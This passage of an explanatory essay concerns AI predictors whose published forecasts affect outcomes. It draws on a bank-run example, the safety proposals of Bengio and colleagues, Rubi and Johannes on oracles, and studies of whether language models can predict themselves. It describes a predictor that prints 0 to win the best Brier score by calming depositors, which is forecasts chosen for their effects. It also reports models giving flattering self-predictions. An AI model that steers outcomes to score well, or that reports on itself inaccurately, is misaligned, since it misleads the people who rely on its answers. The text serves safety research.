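LawZero's predictor is supposed to learn from a fixed set of records, so this problem applies to it. Bengio and colleagues want it to weigh many causal models by how well they explain the records. If it weighted the two towns above equally, it would estimate the risk after outputting "high" to be 0.295.

They also want to train the predictor on questions in "do" form. Training could draw fragments of causal models, set a variable in each, and have the predictor work out what follows. They propose adding artificial situations to the data in which forecasts affect outcomes, which would give the predictor some examples of forecasts having real effects.

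As another part of the remedy, Bengio and colleagues require that no training signal pass back through a released answer. Suppose N is trained with the Brier loss and prints 0.25 in the original town, where a forecast of p makes the risk 0.05 + 0.8p. If the weight adjustments account for the depositors' reaction to the forecast, which the requirement rules out, they push the forecast down, because printing 0.24 would lower the expected loss from 0.1875 to about 0.1834. This continues until N prints 0. If the adjustments instead treat the risk as fixed at 0.25, N keeps printing 0.25, because no other forecast has a lower expected loss.

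Even with that signal blocked, if engineers saved several versions of N and kept the one with the smallest errors after publication, they might keep a version whose answers calm or frighten depositors. Bengio and colleagues therefore also forbid choosing versions by the effects of their released answers.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the aim with a marker that moves one step left or right at each turn. The chance that it moves right equals the released forecast, provided the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is accurate once released, so a predictor could steer the marker without ever being wrong. They define a symmetry condition to limit this. A predictor that meets it must give mirror-image forecasts at mirror-image positions, so it has to forecast 0.50 when the marker is at 0. It can't draw the marker to position 5 from everywhere on the line, but it can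 still draw the marker to 0, because a rule that always pushes towards the middle is its own mirror image.

A partly trained predictor will probably break this condition, so they require only that training treat a predictor and its mirror image alike. A run on the bank and a quiet week are not mirror images, so it is unclear how much this weaker requirement would rule out in that case.

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments on any of this and list empirical validation as future work. They suggest starting by applying their training objective to an existing language model.

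### Predictors that fit the same records

Old records also don't determine what a network will do when people start to read its forecasts. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle that learns from historical data in which its predictions never affected anything. Several different predictors fit such data equally well.

At the bank, suppose N's training records come from years when nobody published a forecast, and that the risk in weeks like this one was 0.10. Each of these predictors would have printed 0.10 in those years, but they differ once the screen is on:

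| What the predictor has learned to do | Forecast | Risk after depositors read it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast a week with an empty screen | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Forecast a week in which the screen shows a simpler program's forecast of 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.154 |
| Correct its forecast for the reaction until it stops changing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Print whatever will get the best Brier score | 0 | 0.05 |

Rubi and Johannes would most like a predictor that ignores every effect of its own predictions. They think training is unlikely to produce one by default, and say nobody knows how to make it more likely. Replacing the predictor's own forecast with a simpler program's, as in the second row, gives a single answer, with no choice among fixed points. But someone has to choose the simpler program, and the answer is wrong once people read it.

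They also consider asking about a world where the oracle doesn't exist. People in that world would still want an answer, so they might build another oracle and ask it. The first oracle would then have to predict the second one's answer and its effects.

Training on erased answers should favour the first row. But Rubi and Johannes point out that users who don't get an answer will probably ask the same oracle again in different words, which causes the same problem as asking a second oracle.

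LawZero's artificial cases would also help distinguish the predictors in the table, since the first predictor would ignore the players' reactions and make errors that training could correct. But a network could learn to allow for reactions in small games and still ignore them at a bank. The games alone wouldn't tell that network apart from one that allows for reactions everywhere.

### Self-fulfilling answers without practice

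Some people in online discussions of oracles think it is enough to train only on forecasts that nobody saw before the event. Others reply that a sufficiently capable model could infer that some forecasts are self-fulfilling, even if its training data contained no examples.

Both claims could be right. N may well learn from economics textbooks that a forecast can start a bank run. That doesn't mean N will choose its forecasts for their effects. But the old records don't rule out that possibility, because the predictor that prints 0 fits them too.

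A network might also reach a self-fulfilling forecast without trying to influence anyone. Suppose N drafts an account of the coming week, including the number on the bank's screen, and revises it until the parts agree. N has learned that the number on the screen is usually right. If the first draft puts 0.10 on the screen, N keeps raising the number to account for the depositors' reaction until it reaches 0.25. This could happen even if N has no information that it is the program behind the screen. In a town where several forecasts would be correct, the first draft could determine which one N reaches.

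Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident, because the harms they consider require many errors that fit together. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to miss a danger 100 times with each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, only a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of predictors would make all 10,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The argument is harder to apply to the bank, because a single number on a screen might be enough to start a run.

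### Can language models predict themselves?

A network that accounts for its own forecasts may need to infer what it would output. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested a simple version of this ability. They put a prompt inside a hypothetical question and asked a language model about its answer to that prompt, such as what the second character would be. They asked about a property of the answer because a model could otherwise succeed by ignoring the hypothetical and answering the prompt. They found the correct reply by running the model on the prompt separately. The models had to respond without writing out their reasoning.

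At first the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. Binder and colleagues then trained Llama 70B to predict itself and GPT-4o to predict Llama, using the same number of examples. Llama's accuracy was 17 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o was the more capable model overall. They concluded that Llama has access to information about itself that another model can't learn from examples of its behaviour. Llama might, for instance, compute its answer internally and then work out a property of that answer. But the models did badly when the property depended on a long answer, such as a story.

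Later work disputes this conclusion. Song and colleagues compared models' statements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' statements did. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) says that Song and colleagues tested 21 models and attributed the agreement to similarity between models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) says that models do predict themselves better than they predict others, because the predicting model and the predicted model then have the same learned concepts, but that this doesn't show that models observe their own processing.

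*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats the comparison with two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on claims about how a model behaves. Each model was trained on claims about itself and on claims about the other. Training helped, but a model trained on claims about the other predicted that model's behavior as well as that model predicted its own. The task and the models differ from those in the 2024 experiment, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that a model's advantage in predicting itself isn't general.

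The broadest test is more negative still. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests, for example how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They then asked the models to predict these rates, and measured the correlation between prediction and behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

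| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves | 0.35 |

Larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying what was particular to their own behavior. The only consistent effect of asking a model about itself was to make its predictions more flattering.

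Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions but also changed the models' behaviour, so the records were partly out of date. The published forecast at the bank has the same problem. A record that stayed accurate after the model learned from it would be a fixed point. Binder and colleagues noticed a smaller shift of this kind, and gave the rival model examples of Llama's behaviour after the shift.

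An accurate report may not involve any self-examination either. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to have random priorities reported how much each priority affected their choices. The reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the priorities that actually drove the choices. But the models could have learned facts about those priorities during training and then recalled them.

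### Outputs the network would never give

Binder and colleagues could check every prediction by running the model on the hypothetical prompt. They asked the model what it would output if given a different input, whereas the engineer's question about 0.60 keeps Monday's data and supposes a different output. If N always prints 0.25 on those data, no run of N can show what would happen if it printed 0.60. Even a perfect prediction of its own output would only be 0.25.

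Theories of predictors that model themselves must address this gap. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor's being part of the world makes the world harder to model, and cite a 2025 framework by Meulemans and colleagues for learning among several agents. Adding a self-model to N wouldn't by itself settle how N should use it. If N learned from its past forecasts that it prints high numbers when withdrawals are high, it might treat "you output 0.60" as evidence of high withdrawals. If the question specifies the withdrawals, N can't make that inference, but an accurate self-model then gives 0.60 a probability of almost zero, so N would have to extrapolate from other cases.

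The engineer can still test N's answer to the "do" question about the screen. She can display 0.60 on randomly chosen Mondays, whatever N returns, and compare how often runs occur with that answer. Suppose the rating agency has a copy of N, and the risk is again 0.425 if only the screen shows 0.60 and 0.53 if the copy also returns 0.60. She should then find a risk of 0.425.

But N might answer 0.53 if its training examples always changed a forecast and every copy of it together. The engineer could confirm that figure too, by changing the number on both machines. Neither test would show which figure correctly answers "if you were to output 0.60", so N's reply would depend on which examples the engineers chose.
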